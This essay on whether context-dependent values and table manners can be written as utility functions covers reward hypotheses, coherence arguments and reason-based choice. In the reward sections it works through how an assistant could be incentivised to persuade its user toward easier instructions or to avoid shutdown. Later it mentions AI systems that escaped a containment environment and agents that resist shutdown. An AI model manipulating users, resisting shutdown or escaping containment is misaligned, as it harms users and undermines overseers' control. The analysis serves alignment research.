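Later work looked for the exact conditions under which rewards suffice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) aims to specify every requirement that goals must meet for Sutton's hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting the hypothesis itself. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are not enough for a plain sum of rewards, even when preferences about the future depend only on the current state. The preferences must also satisfy an additivity axiom. Otherwise the representation needs another signal, which multiplies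 later rewards. For instance, a host might value each of a guest's kind acts at 1 before the guest breaks a promise and at 0.5 afterward. Applying a multiplier of 0.5 at the moment of the breach gives the right total, whereas a plain sum does so only if the state records the breach.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for three kinds of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. An assistant that must always leave its user able to refuse has a modal task, even if the user never refuses.

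A single fixed policy, by contrast, is easy to reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* notes that a designer can give +1 for the action the policy prescribes in each state and −1 for any other, which is nearly the same as the construction with ones and zeros. A reward function can fail to capture a goal when the goal also specifies which policies are equally acceptable or which mistakes are worse than others.

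This is a serious problem for anyone who trains an agent on a reward function without checking what the state records. It is a weaker objection to the claim that any contextual value can be written as a utility function, because that claim allows any feature of the context as an input, including the past.

### Comparing one context with another

The numbers in a utility function can also imply comparisons that nobody made. *Ordinal, nonlinear context-dependence* (O'Callaghan, 2013) represents how people rank their options within each context. It leaves out comparisons between contexts, even if people could make them, to avoid assuming anything about them. The flood planner in his *Context and Decision* does make such comparisons. The 2013 paper also leaves open whether people know which context they are in. A function *U*(*x*, *c*) represents their preferences if, within each context, a preferred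 option gets a higher number. As with the ones and zeros of the general construction, any order-preserving change to the numbers for one context leaves the representation correct. If the numbers also have to rank gambles within each context, we can still multiply them by a positive constant and add another constant, choosing both separately for each context.

O'Callaghan's example is a well-known economic model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people judge their wealth against a reference level. For a given amount of wealth, utility falls as the reference level rises. Taken literally, this means people prefer a low reference level to a high one. O'Callaghan thinks this ranking of reference levels is arbitrary. He also proves that, under fairly mild conditions, the utility function can vary continuously with the context. But continuity doesn't settle comparisons between contexts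 either, because we could add any continuous function of the context to every option's score and the utility function would still be continuous.

The arbitrary comparisons are harmless unless an agent uses them, and an agent that adds up rewards over time has to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI assistant with a reward function *R*(*s*, *c*), where *s* is the state and *c* is the context, such as the user's current instruction. The assistant's utility over a history is Σₜ *R*(*sₜ*, *cₜ*), so a reward of 1 in one context counts as much as a reward of 1 in any other. If some contexts offer more reward, the assistant has a reason to get into them and stay there, for example by persuading the user to give it easier instructions.

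Suppose an assistant has ten steps left. In context A the user wants simple summaries, and the assistant earns 1 per step. In context B the user wants help with a difficult piece of writing, and the assistant earns 0.6 per step. The assistant starts in B and can use one step to persuade the user to ask for summaries instead, earning nothing for that step.

| Rewards | Stay in B | Persuade the user, then work in A |
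|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 + 9 × 1 = 9 |
| With 0.5 added to every reward in B | 10 × 1.1 = 11 | 0.5 + 9 × 1 = 9.5 |

The assistant does better by persuading the user under the original rewards, but by getting on with the writing if 0.5 is added to every reward in B. The addition doesn't change the order of any two rewards within B, so judgments about what is better in B don't determine which version is right. The assistant's behaviour changes only because B's rewards rise relative to A's. Any addition above 1/3 makes staying in B better.

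Common ways of learning from human comparisons leave the same constant open. A standard model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common in machine learning, assumes that people usually choose the option with higher utility but sometimes make mistakes. Given two replies to one prompt, the probability that a person picks the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*U*₁ − *U*₂))),

where *β* measures how reliably the person chooses the better reply. Adding 0.5 to both utilities leaves their difference, and therefore the probability, the same. Any number of comparisons between replies to the same prompt would fit both versions of the rewards equally well. A designer needs comparisons between contexts, or an assumption about them, to decide between the two.

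Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat shutdown as a switch to a context that never gives any reward. In the original example, an assistant that stays in B would lose 6 units of reward if it were shut down at the start, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. Subtracting 1 from every reward in B again leaves the ranking of actions within B unchanged, but ten steps of writing now total −4, so an assistant with no way out of B would do better to shut down.

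The incentive arises only if a system plans across contexts and can influence which one comes next. A translation program that handles one text at a time and has no representation of its user can do neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that context-sensitive rewards may be adequate for such systems. The argument establishes that more general assistants have this incentive, but how strongly a particular trained system would act on it is an empirical question.

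### Preferences within a fixed schedule

As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose agents whose preferences are complete only within a fixed schedule of contexts. A schedule lists the contexts and when each takes effect. "B for all ten steps" and "B for one step, then A for nine" are two different schedules. The agent ranks any two histories that share a schedule, so if it stays in B throughout, it prefers a total of 6 to a total of 5. It has a preferential gap between any two histories with different schedules, so it does not prefer the 9 to the 6. It still tries to do well at whatever the user asks, but the higher rewards in A give it no reason to change what the user asks for. The proposal builds on Thornley's (2024) work on agents that neither seek nor avoid shutdown.

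Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that a designer could instead keep complete preferences and carefully balance the utilities across contexts. Adding 0.4 to every reward in B means that ordinary work earns 1 a step in both contexts, so spending a step on persuasion only loses reward. But this balance depends on how good the assistant is at each kind of work. If it improves at difficult writing and its original reward in B rises from 0.6 to 0.9, it earns 1.3 a step there. An assistant that starts in A would then gain by spending one unpaid step steering the user toward difficult writing, since it would earn 9 × 1.3 = 11.7 rather than the 10 it would earn by staying in A. Any small improvement to one option breaks a tie but can leave a preference gap in place, as it did for the person choosing between staying and moving. This gives incomplete preferences an advantage over balanced ones when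 the designer can't predict what the agent will earn.

However, a gap in an agent's preferences is weaker than an objection to manipulation. An agent with no preference between two schedules might still persuade the user, because it has to do something and nothing in its preferences rules persuasion out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that such an agent would have no reliable disposition to manipulate the schedule. They also grant that complete preferences can sometimes be safe, for instance if the system remains uncertain about which utility function it should maximize. They add that incomplete preferences may be unnecessary if powerful AI systems stay limited in scope. It is also unclear how to build incomplete preferences into a system at scale. Thornley and colleagues (2024) describe a training scheme for the shutdown case, but it may not work for changes of context.

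A defender of utility functions could also subtract 10 from any history in which the assistant manipulates its user. In the original example, the persuasive assistant's total would fall from 9 to −1, and it would stay in B. But the designer must then specify which attempts at persuasion count as manipulation and which are honest advice that the user would do better with a summary. "Manipulative" is a thick concept, so the penalty works only if the designer has already represented a thick concept.

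### Decisions made as a group

Edelman and colleagues make the broader claim that some social decisions cannot be represented "as individual preference optimization at all", citing Anderson's *Unstrapping the straitjacket of 'preference'* (2001). The claim concerns people who act as members of a group, or who ask what would happen if everybody reasoned as they do. Such people may vote, or refuse to free-ride, even when they could do better for themselves by acting alone.

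We can test the claim on two neighbours who share a staircase. If both clean it, each gets a net benefit of 3, after effort. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one cleans, the cleaner gets 0 and the other gets 4. A neighbour who maximizes this benefit never cleans, because not cleaning gives 4 instead of 3 if the other cleans, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. A neighbour who asks what would happen if they both reasoned alike compares 3 with 1, and cleans.

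A utility function for the neighbour who cleans is easy to write. The general construction gives 1 to cleaning and 0 to not cleaning. A more informative version adds 2 to the benefit whenever this neighbour cleans. Cleaning then scores 5 and not cleaning scores 4 if the other neighbour also cleans, and the scores are 2 and 1 if the other doesn't. So if "represented" means that some function of one person's options gives the highest score to what that person does, the claim by Edelman and colleagues is false, whether the person chose by thinking about "me" or about "us".

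The claim is more plausible as a statement about reasons. Edelman and colleagues object that economists who assign "intrinsic rewards" to following a norm explain it in a way that doesn't fit, and the extra 2 is a reward of that kind. Suppose the building is about to be demolished. Cleaning is now wasted effort, so each neighbour gets 0.5 if both clean and 1 if neither does. If only one cleans, that neighbour gets 0 and the other gets 1.5. A neighbour who asks what would happen if they both reasoned alike compares 0.5 with 1 and stops cleaning. With the extra 2, the function still favours cleaning, by 2.5 to 1.5 if the other neighbour cleans and by 2 to 1 if not. We could repair the function by adding the 2 only when both neighbours are better off if both clean, but we would find that condition by looking at how the neighbour reasons.

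The word "preference" also contributes to the disagreement. Anderson points out that economists base their theories of individual behaviour, welfare and rationality all on preferences. A function that assigns 1 to cleaning the stairs describes the neighbour's behaviour, but it doesn't follow that cleaning makes the neighbour better off, or that the neighbour cleans to satisfy a preference.

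## The objection that a formula fitting every behaviour says nothing

A critic can accept that some function *U*(*x*, *c*) reproduces a polite guest's choices and still think this does nothing for the defender's case, because other functions reproduce the choices of a rude guest or of one who tosses a coin. On this view, the general construction works for politeness only because it works for every behaviour.

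The best-known version of this objection comes from a debate about AI systems, not about thick values. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recount, alignment researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced AI systems will act like expected-utility maximizers. The argument is that if rationality requires maximizing expected utility, and intelligence implies rationality, then any sufficiently intelligent agent that acts on human values must eventually turn those values into a utility function. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this conclusion puts no constraint on how an agent behaves, because every agent maximizes some utility function, whatever it does.

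### An agent that only twitches

Shah was answering "coherence arguments", which use money pumps to argue that agents who violate the axioms of expected utility will lose things they value. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), he replies that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. His example is a robot that lies on the ground and twitches. Suppose a random number generator drives its motors, so that it jerks left or right ten times, in one of 2¹⁰ (1,024) possible sequences. Once the robot has finished, we can give a score of 1 to the sequence that occurred and 0 to the other 1,023, and by that measure the robot has maximized its utility perfectly. But the robot was not trying to twitch, and it would do nothing to protect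 its battery. If it had broken down after the sixth jerk, a function that gives 1 to "six jerks and a breakdown" would have fitted just as well.

A stock example in the same debate is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Whether she is incoherent depends on what her preferences are about. If they are about states, meaning which city she is in, each payment shows that she prefers the next city to the last, and the three preferences form a loop that no utility function fits. If they are about histories, meaning the whole sequence of events, she may have preferred a $150 round trip to an evening at home, which would be an ordinary and coherent preference.

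If preferences are over complete histories, an observer also can't show that they are circular, because the same options would have to come up again and a complete history happens only once. When the traveller leaves San Francisco a second time, she is older and remembers the first trip, so she is choosing between different histories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that expected utility theory constrains only instrumental preferences, not intrinsic ones. It gives grounds to criticize the traveller for paying to leave Berkeley if all she wants is to be there, but not for wanting to go round in a circle.

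### From fitting everything to predicting nothing

Shah concluded that because coherence excludes no behaviour, it cannot imply that an AI system pursues goals. The same reasoning applies to politeness.

1. For every pattern of choices, there is a function *U*(*x*, *c*) that the pattern maximizes.
2. So no pattern of choices could show that the claim "this guest maximizes some *U*(*x*, *c*)" is false.
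3. A claim that every pattern satisfies gives an observer no reason to expect one pattern rather than another.
4. So the claim is as true of a guest who declines apples at random as of a polite one, and it cannot be what distinguishes them.

Suppose a guest attends ten dinners, with one apple in the bowl at the first five and two at the other five. A polite guest declines at the first five and takes an apple at the others, while a random guest tosses a coin each time. Of the 1,024 possible patterns of taking and declining, the rule against taking the last apple allows only one, while the coin gives each the same chance, 1 in 1,024. Seeing the polite pattern therefore favours politeness over the coin by 1,024 to 1. But the claim that the guest maximizes some *U*(*x*, *c*) allows all 1,024 patterns and makes none more likely than the others, so watching all ten dinners gives an observer no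 evidence for or against it.

The argument depends on the defender claiming only that some function fits the behaviour. A function that assigns −1 to taking the last apple, 1 to taking any other and 0 to taking nothing allows only the polite pattern, so it predicts as much as the rule does. If a defender names this function before the dinners, the guest's choices could prove the claim wrong. They could not disprove the claim that some function exists, unless there is also a limit on what the function may take as an input.

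AI Impacts gives a reason to think twitching agents are rare. Take an agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball for any number of blue balls between ten and fifteen. If something pushes it to become more coherent, it will more likely settle on a fixed rate of twelve than start to care about one exact sequence of trades. AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, and would end up with more consistent versions of those preferences.

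This is plausible, but the prediction comes almost entirely from the assumption about what the agent wanted at the start. It also requires some pressure on the agent to change. AI Impacts notes that an agent will change only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to care, and is able to alter its own preferences, but does not say how strong the pressure is. For table manners the pressure must be close to zero, because nobody makes a living by exploiting dinner guests' inconsistent choices.

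### Where the emptiness comes from

Economists had a similar argument decades earlier about the hypothesis that people maximize. Lawrence Boland claimed in 1981 that nobody can falsify the statement "all decision-makers maximize something". He reasoned that there are infinitely many things a person might be maximizing, so no one can check them all.

Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, showed that this reasoning fails by constructing a silly claim of the same form: everyone brought up outside a clinical environment breathed in, during the first year of life, some air pollutant that makes people completely bald by twenty-five. Like Boland's statement, this claim is about an infinite class of people and asserts that something exists for each of them, yet one person in that class who has hair at thirty refutes it.

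On their account, the maximization hypothesis excludes some behaviour as long as the options stay fixed. They define a maximizer as someone whose choices from every menu fit a single ranking of all the options, whatever the person is maximizing. The dinner guest fails this test if the options are apple 1, apple 2 and nothing. Even so, Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that an outside observer can never establish from choices alone whether a person passes or fails the test. The guest's case suggests why, since an observer who sees the guest decline cannot tell whether the guest has reversed a ranking or regards the last apple as a different kind of option.

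Game theorists already accept this. In one of the games that Dasgupta and colleagues describe, a player who can choose strategy *a*, *b* or *c* chooses *a*, but chooses *c* over *a* if *b* becomes unavailable. As a choice between strategies, this is as inconsistent as the guest's behaviour. The player's choice changes because removing *b* changes what the other player will do, and so changes what *a* and *c* lead to. The player's preferences over outcomes stay the same.

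The emptiness comes from the freedom to redescribe the options after seeing the choices, not from the requirement to maximize, which is demanding without that freedom. Using *U*(*x*, *c*) with unlimited contexts allows such redescription from the start.

### Three different complaints

Critics who call the representation empty may mean that it rules out no behaviour, that it gives no reasons for the choices, or that it is no shorter than the list of choices it encodes. One of these objections can apply to a description of the guest even if the others don't.

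| Description of the guest | Excludes some behaviour? | Gives a reason? | Shorter than the list of choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones and zeros, filled in after the dinners | No | No | No |
| Ones and zeros, written down before the dinners | Yes | No | No |
| The same score for every option | No | No | Yes |
| −1 for taking the last apple, 1 for taking any other, 0 for nothing | Yes | No | Yes |
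| "Leaves the last apple so that someone else can have it" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A utility function that gives every option the same score fits any behaviour, because someone who is indifferent to everything may do anything. It is about as short as a description can be, so a description can be short and still rule nothing out. A list of ones and zeros written down in advance is long and gives no insight into the guest, but the guest would refute it by taking a single apple that it did not predict.

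The complaint about length is serious, since ordinary utility functions are useful largely because they are short. With 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs, and an observer who knows nothing about the person's preferences would have to record a choice for each. If the preferences form a ranking, 100 numbers are enough. But if the scores can depend on the menu in any way, the general construction needs a separate set of scores for every menu, and there are more than 10³⁰ menus with at least two of the 100 options.

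The complaint about reasons applies even to a short function that predicts every choice correctly. Edelman and colleagues give the example of two communities, one that ranks free speech above content moderation and one that ranks them the other way. Members of the first may think that free speech helps people find the truth, and members of the second that human dignity and safety come first. They can argue about this and perhaps change each other's minds. If a system has only the two rankings, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste. Likewise, when a society that accepted slavery comes to reject it, the rankings change, but they don't show that the change is an improvement. A better fit to people's choices would not help, because the rankings may already be accurate in every detail.

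### What "impractically large" concedes

Edelman and colleagues concede that preference models could record reasons, though not "without impractically large state spaces". The objection about reasons therefore depends on the objection about length, and the length is open to dispute.

If a designer adds ten yes-or-no facts about the guest's reasons to each state, such as whether anyone else wants the apple and whether the guest believes so, the number of states is multiplied by 1,024. A table with one entry per state would soon become unmanageable, but if the guest's choice depends on only two of the ten facts, a formula can include just those two. Large state spaces are therefore a problem mainly for someone who doesn't yet know which facts matter.

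A better argument is that even a compact formula shows only that one thing depends on another, not why. A function might give good health a score of 10 for people with young children and 6 for everyone else. This fits a mother who looks after her health so that she can be there for her children. It fits equally well a mother who takes no interest in her health but has a doctor who nags parents more than other patients. The function's designer can add an input for whether she would endorse the connection on reflection, but the designer is then using their own understanding of reasons to distinguish the two cases.

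Edelman and colleagues find the same pattern in attempts to clean up preference data. Some behavioural economists separate "normative" preferences from "behavioral" ones. Some welfare economists discard choices made under "ancillary conditions" such as addiction, and others "launder" preferences to correct for bias. Each method needs someone to decide what counts as a bias or an ancillary condition, and that decision cannot be derived from the preferences themselves. The cleaned-up preferences may still form a utility function, but the difficult judgements are made outside it.

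### Generality is no fault in a language

A defender can reply that *U*(*x*, *c*) is a notation for values, and that it is useful because it can express the values of the polite guest, the boor and the coin-tosser alike. A particular utility function still rules out some behaviour. Similarly, English can describe all three people, but a particular English sentence still has content because it excludes some possibilities.

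Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theory*, distinguish economics proper, which studies things like markets and voting, from economic methods, which are tools that economists use and which "do not model a reality". This distinction supports the reply, because if *U*(*x*, *c*) is a tool, it does not have to rule out any behaviour.

Gilboa and colleagues also discuss theorems showing that anything can happen. One concerns excess demand, the amount by which buyers want more of a good than sellers offer. It shows that any pattern of excess demand that meets two basic conditions can arise in some competitive economy. This is a poor result about economies by the usual standard that a theory should rule things out. But they value it as guidance for economists, who learn from it not to expect predictions from the assumption of competitive equilibrium alone.

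The general construction gives a *U*(*x*, *c*) that fits any pattern of choices, however contextual, so critics have no reason to keep looking for an exception. For the same reason, defenders who find that some function fits courage have not discovered anything about courage.

The reply therefore succeeds, but a defender who relies on it can no longer claim that courageous or polite people are really maximizing something. The choice of notation also becomes a practical question, and utility functions may be the less useful option. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) makes this point about economics. It accepts that in many situations one can redefine the outcomes to include the menu or the procedure, but argues that other representations may still be insightful, because it is an open question whether to model every decision as motivated by its consequences. We can describe a guest who follows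 the rule "never take the last one" as someone who dislikes outcomes in which he has taken the last one, but the rule is closer to how he decides.

### Are thick models just as flexible?

The charge of emptiness can also be made against *Full-Stack Alignment*, the paper that raises it. Its case study is moral graph elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about a difficult decision and asks what they would pay attention to. The case study defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". The criteria are phrases in ordinary language. One participant, for instance, wanted a person facing a hard choice to have opportunities to consult trusted mentors.

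But a phrase can express anything. For the coin-tossing guest, the criterion could be "whether the coin came up heads", and for the robot, "whether this is the next movement in the sequence". If any phrase is allowed, every behaviour has a trivial thick model, just as it has a trivial utility function. Edelman and colleagues cannot easily dismiss this objection, since they themselves object to writing values as text because doing so places no constraints on what counts as a value.

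They answer that a thick model adds the constraints, and the coin-tosser's criterion seems to fail all of them. Obeying a coin at dinner is not obviously part of living well, no community has adopted it as a norm, and it doesn't correct an error or omission in an older value. They also suggest requiring that a value remain beneficial across many people and situations, as honesty tends to do but obeying a coin about apples does not.

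Tests like these let a thick model exclude some things, which *U*(*x*, *c*) with unlimited inputs can't do. But the exclusion comes from the tests, and someone has to judge whether a criterion passes them. An economist could fairly ask Edelman and colleagues what counts as living well, just as they ask economists what counts as "full information".

Defenders of thick models can reasonably reply that everyone relies on judgments about what values are, and that it is better to admit it. A researcher could ask people to make infinitely many comparisons, so even one who collects only preferences must decide which comparisons are worth asking about. To find out whether a person values integrity, the researcher has to know that questions about keeping promises under pressure are relevant, and that already requires some idea of what integrity is. Thick models make that idea explicit, so that other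 people can inspect it and object.

The tests can also disagree. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, an early abolitionist's norm would have failed a test of community acceptance but could have passed as an improvement on the prevailing norm. Requiring a norm to pass every test would exclude the abolitionist's, while requiring it to pass only one would admit much more, possibly including some of the slogans and fads that thick models are supposed to filter out. How much a thick model excludes therefore depends on which tests it uses and how strictly people apply them.

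A designer could apply these tests without giving up utility functions, by accepting a function *U*(*x*, *c*) only if each of its inputs passed them. The designer would then reject a function that made politeness depend on a coin toss. The two sides would then be arguing about which inputs to allow.

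## The middle view that restricted inputs give a utility function content

On a middle view, a utility function becomes informative once we limit what it may take as an input. People on opposite sides of the debate over Shah's argument came close to agreeing on this. One participant held that expected utility theory has real implications for a bacterium swimming in search of food, because the bacterium has to use scarce food efficiently. Shah agreed that when researchers study a particular system, it is often obvious what to count as a resource or an outcome, and the theory then has content. He objected only to drawing conclusions about AI systems from coherence without any such assumptions.

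Somebody has to supply the limits, and different suppliers exclude different behaviour.

### Differences that could justify a preference

In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could justify preferring one to the other. Taking the last apple can count as a different outcome from taking one of two, because it leaves none for anyone else and a person could reasonably care about that. The dinner guest's choices on both evenings then fit a single ranking.

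Someone who chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry, and a cherry over an apple still violates transitivity under Broome's rule. The violation would disappear if each fruit were split into two outcomes, so that an apple offered with a banana differed from an apple offered with a cherry. But the other fruit on offer is normally no reason to value an apple more or less, so under the rule there are only three outcomes.

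To apply the rule, we have to judge what could justify a preference, and we can't do that from the choices alone. A guest who declines apples only on Fridays seems to choose arbitrarily until we learn that she fasts on Fridays for religious reasons. Two observers might agree about everything she did but disagree about whether a fast is a reason to refuse an apple, and therefore about whether she is consistent.

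Broome used this point against a position he called moderate Humeanism, after David Hume, on which any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. A moderate Humean can criticize someone for having circular preferences among fruits, but not for wanting something pointless or cruel. If we may split outcomes however we like, coherence excludes nothing. If we may split them only where a difference could justify a preference, we have to treat some preferences as unreasonable in themselves, which the Humean wanted to avoid. Broome returned to the problem in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993).

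In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier accepted that splitting outcomes finely threatens to make the axioms trivial, and that no behaviour could then reveal a circular preference. His solution was, roughly, to ask the person. Someone whose choices are circular is inconsistent by her own account if she says that an apple is the same to her whatever she turned down for it. This keeps the observer's opinions about what is reasonable out of the theory, but it excludes less than Broome's rule, since anyone who sincerely cares which fruit she turned down counts as consistent.

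*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) gives another defense of moderate Humeanism. On this account, decision theorists presuppose that their description of a decision captures everything relevant to the agent, and their theory doesn't determine whether that description is legitimate. Determining that requires a theory of representation, which still has to be developed. This seems a fair reply to Broome, but it means that a Humean can't use the axioms alone to distinguish a polite guest from an arbitrary one.

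### Outcomes that somebody cares about

A participant in the debate over Shah's twitching robot proposed a limit on utility functions that doesn't require any judgment about justification. The proposal sorts the complete histories the world might have into groups. Two histories belong to the same group if no optimization process in our world, such as evolution or the training of a machine-learning system, is likely to distinguish between them. A utility function must then give all the histories in a group the same score.

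Probably nothing in our world selects robots for jerking left and right in one exact sequence. If all 1,024 sequences use the same power and break nothing, they belong to one group, so no utility function can give 1 to the sequence that occurred and 0 to the rest.

This removes one explanation of the twitching, but a function that scores every group equally still permits the twitching. The limit excludes behaviour only when an agent's choices conflict over something that an optimization process tracks. For example, the traveller pays $150 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, Berkeley and back. If the groups record only where she is in the evening and how much money she has, then by making the trip she ranks being at home without the $150 above being at home with it. If she refuses the next evening to give a stranger $150 for nothing, she ranks the same two outcomes the other way, and no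 utility function over these groups fits both choices. But railway companies care whether passengers enjoy the ride, and if the groups record that too, her choices are coherent.

This proposal handles the polite guest well. Parents correct children who grab the last apple, and hosts may stop inviting adults who do, so histories in which a guest takes the last apple belong in a different group from histories in which the guest leaves it. In many households nobody cares which hand a guest uses to take an apple, but in some cultures using the left hand is rude. Whoever draws up the groups therefore has to know the local customs, though they need not endorse them.

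A simpler limit, letting a utility function score only the state of the world at a given moment, would exclude too much. An author may want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years, but no snapshot of the world could show whether that had happened, since records might be missing or forged. A musician who wants to play a song from beginning to end would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely remembering the rest.

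Shah had already agreed that nobody would build an AI system with such a strange utility function, but he pointed out that this is an empirical fact about people, or about the processes that build agents. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who broadly sided with Shah, added that coherence arguments do not help much once an argument depends on such facts.

### Pressure from training

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence can matter without ruling out any behaviour, because it can make some behaviour less likely. The pressure towards coherence acts on an agent's actual preferences, however its actions look from outside. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are enjoying each other's company. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give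 way. Both cars are still, but the arguing couple will probably drive off eventually.

In a more practical example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then switches to an evenings-only deal that saves $1 a week. The user now pays $6 for what looks like less than the original membership. Some utility function fits these actions, such as one that values talking to the gym's sales bot. But if the assistant actually wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

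Grace imagines an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. This agent is coherent, so it has no reason of its own to change, but its owner may have a reason to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the agent buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. So a coherent agent may still lose a context-dependent value because its makers do not share it.

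In 2026, another participant in the debate made the stronger claim that reinforcement learning would remove any preference for histories full of circular trades if it graded later outcomes. Such training would penalize an agent that falls for a money pump, for instance by paying a penny for each swap around a circle of apples, bananas and cherries. The participant cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which AI systems had hacked their way out of the environment meant to contain them, and argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too incoherent to escape.

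Someone else replied that the argument must first show that the agent cares about outcomes. Only then does it follow that a highly capable agent will do things like acquire resources and resist shutdown. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first step, and the person replying strongly expected powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But no theorem guarantees this, because an agent could want to act at random without planning ahead and be perfectly good at it.

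The reply seems right, and table manners show why the missing part matters. Suppose we train a guest over ten dinners, with one apple in the bowl at five of them and two at the other five. If each apple eaten earns a point, a polite guest, who leaves the last apple, scores 5 and a guest who always takes an apple scores 10, so training will tend to remove the politeness. If the grader also deducts 2 points for taking a last apple, the polite guest still scores 5, but the other guest scores 5 × 1 + 5 × (1 − 2) = 0. A habit of taking the apple on the left would persist under either system, because it loses no points. Training therefore excludes whatever loses points, and whether politeness is an arbitrary preference over histories or a value worth keeping depends on the person who designs the grading.

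### Properties that move the chooser

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, look to the chooser's psychology for the limits on inputs. In their model, people see each option as a bundle of properties and care about only some of them. A shopper may care that a yoghurt is low-fat and fruit-flavoured, but not whether its label has an even number of letters.

A modeller begins with a set *P* of properties that might matter. Some belong to an option wherever it appears, such as a fruit's size. Others belong to the context, such as whether the basket contains any chocolate-covered fruit. Relational properties depend on both. In their main example, a choice of fruit is "polite" if the fruit is not the last of its kind in the basket. Dietrich and List then explain a person's choices by a "reasons structure", which has two parts:

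- a salience function *M*, which gives, for each context *c*, the set *M*(*c*) of properties that the person cares about there
- a preference relation that ranks bundles of properties and stays the same in every context.

If *P*(*x*, *c*) is the set of all the listed properties that option *x* has in context *c*, the person perceives *x* as the bundle

*x*_c = *P*(*x*, *c*) ∩ *M*(*c*),

which contains just the properties that *x* has and the person cares about in that context. The person chooses an option whose bundle ranks highest. To stop modellers from inventing changes of motive, Dietrich and List require *M* to be the same in any two contexts with the same context properties.

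One of their characters, Polite Pauline, always cares about size and politeness. She ranks every polite choice above every impolite one, and otherwise prefers bigger fruit. If the basket holds two small apples and a big banana, she perceives each apple as {small, polite} and the banana as {big}, so she takes an apple. Weak-willed William has the same ranking, but the smell of chocolate makes him forget about politeness. If someone adds a small chocolate-covered pear to the basket, Pauline still takes an apple, but William takes the banana.

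Neither Pauline nor William has a fixed ranking of fruit, so standard choice theory would class both as irrational. Dietrich and List can distinguish them by their motives. Pauline has stable motives that refer to the context, which Dietrich and List regard as a sophisticated kind of rationality. William's motives change with the context, as often happens when people respond to how a choice is framed.

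Broome would redescribe the options, but they argue that a modeller doesn't know beforehand which properties a person will notice. Also, a slice of cake can be the largest on one tray and the second largest on another, and calling it two different slices would hide that it is the same one.

The model is most useful when the options are new. A ranking of apples and bananas gives no prediction about mangoes. But a basket with two small mangoes and one big papaya offers the same bundles as the basket with the apples and the banana, so anyone who saw Pauline take an apple can predict that she will take a mango. Dietrich and List call this a "cautious" prediction because the new basket must offer exactly the same bundles of properties in *P* as an old one. They prove that such predictions are correct if some reasons structure explains all the person's choices, including unobserved ones.

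If a big chocolate-covered pear replaces the papaya, and we have never seen Pauline choose when chocolate was on offer, then no earlier basket matches this one. We can still make what Dietrich and List call a "courageous" prediction by assuming that she will care about the same properties as before. She would then perceive the mangoes as {small, polite} and the pear as {big}, and take a mango. But we may have been watching William, who would have made all the same choices without chocolate but would now take the pear. Dietrich and List accept that courageous predictions are reliable only if the observed contexts are varied enough to reveal such differences.

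What the model excludes depends on *P*. If *P* contains only size, politeness and the presence of chocolate, the model excludes someone who always takes a big apple over a big banana when both are the last of their kind, because the two have the same properties. But if *P* can include properties such as "is this apple, in this basket, on this evening", the model fits every pattern of choice. Dietrich and List prove this and note that ordinary preferences have the same weakness when the options are divided finely enough.

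They regard the choice of *P* as an auxiliary hypothesis, like a statistician's choice of explanatory variables, and argue that all scientific theories depend on such hypotheses. When Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, Urbain Le Verrier tried to save the theory by postulating an unseen planet, Vulcan. A modeller who adds a property to *P* whenever someone makes a surprising choice does much the same. The comparison with other sciences shows that a theory can rest on assumptions without being empty, as long as the modeller does not keep changing them to fit the results.

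Even with *P* fixed, a person's choices can fit more than one explanation of their motives. Chocoholic Coco takes any fruit when there is no chocolate in the basket, but the largest one when there is. Perhaps the smell makes him start caring about size. Or perhaps his motives never change, and he ranks fruit by size only in bundles that include the presence of chocolate. Dietrich and List prove that every explanation with changing motives has an equivalent with constant ones. They suggest choosing the simpler explanation, or using other evidence, such as what people say about their motives.

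*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* applies a similar test of simplicity to utility functions. On one version, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as maximizing expected utility. The twitching robot fails this test because a program that just prints "twitch" repeatedly is shorter than one that models the whole world and works out which twitch has the highest utility. On a looser version, a system is goal-directed if treating it as maximizing expected utility is the most useful way for a particular observer to model it. Shah objected that this counts too many systems as goal-directed, because people who know little about computers may find it easiest to think of a laptop as pursuing a goal.

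### What the two sides still dispute

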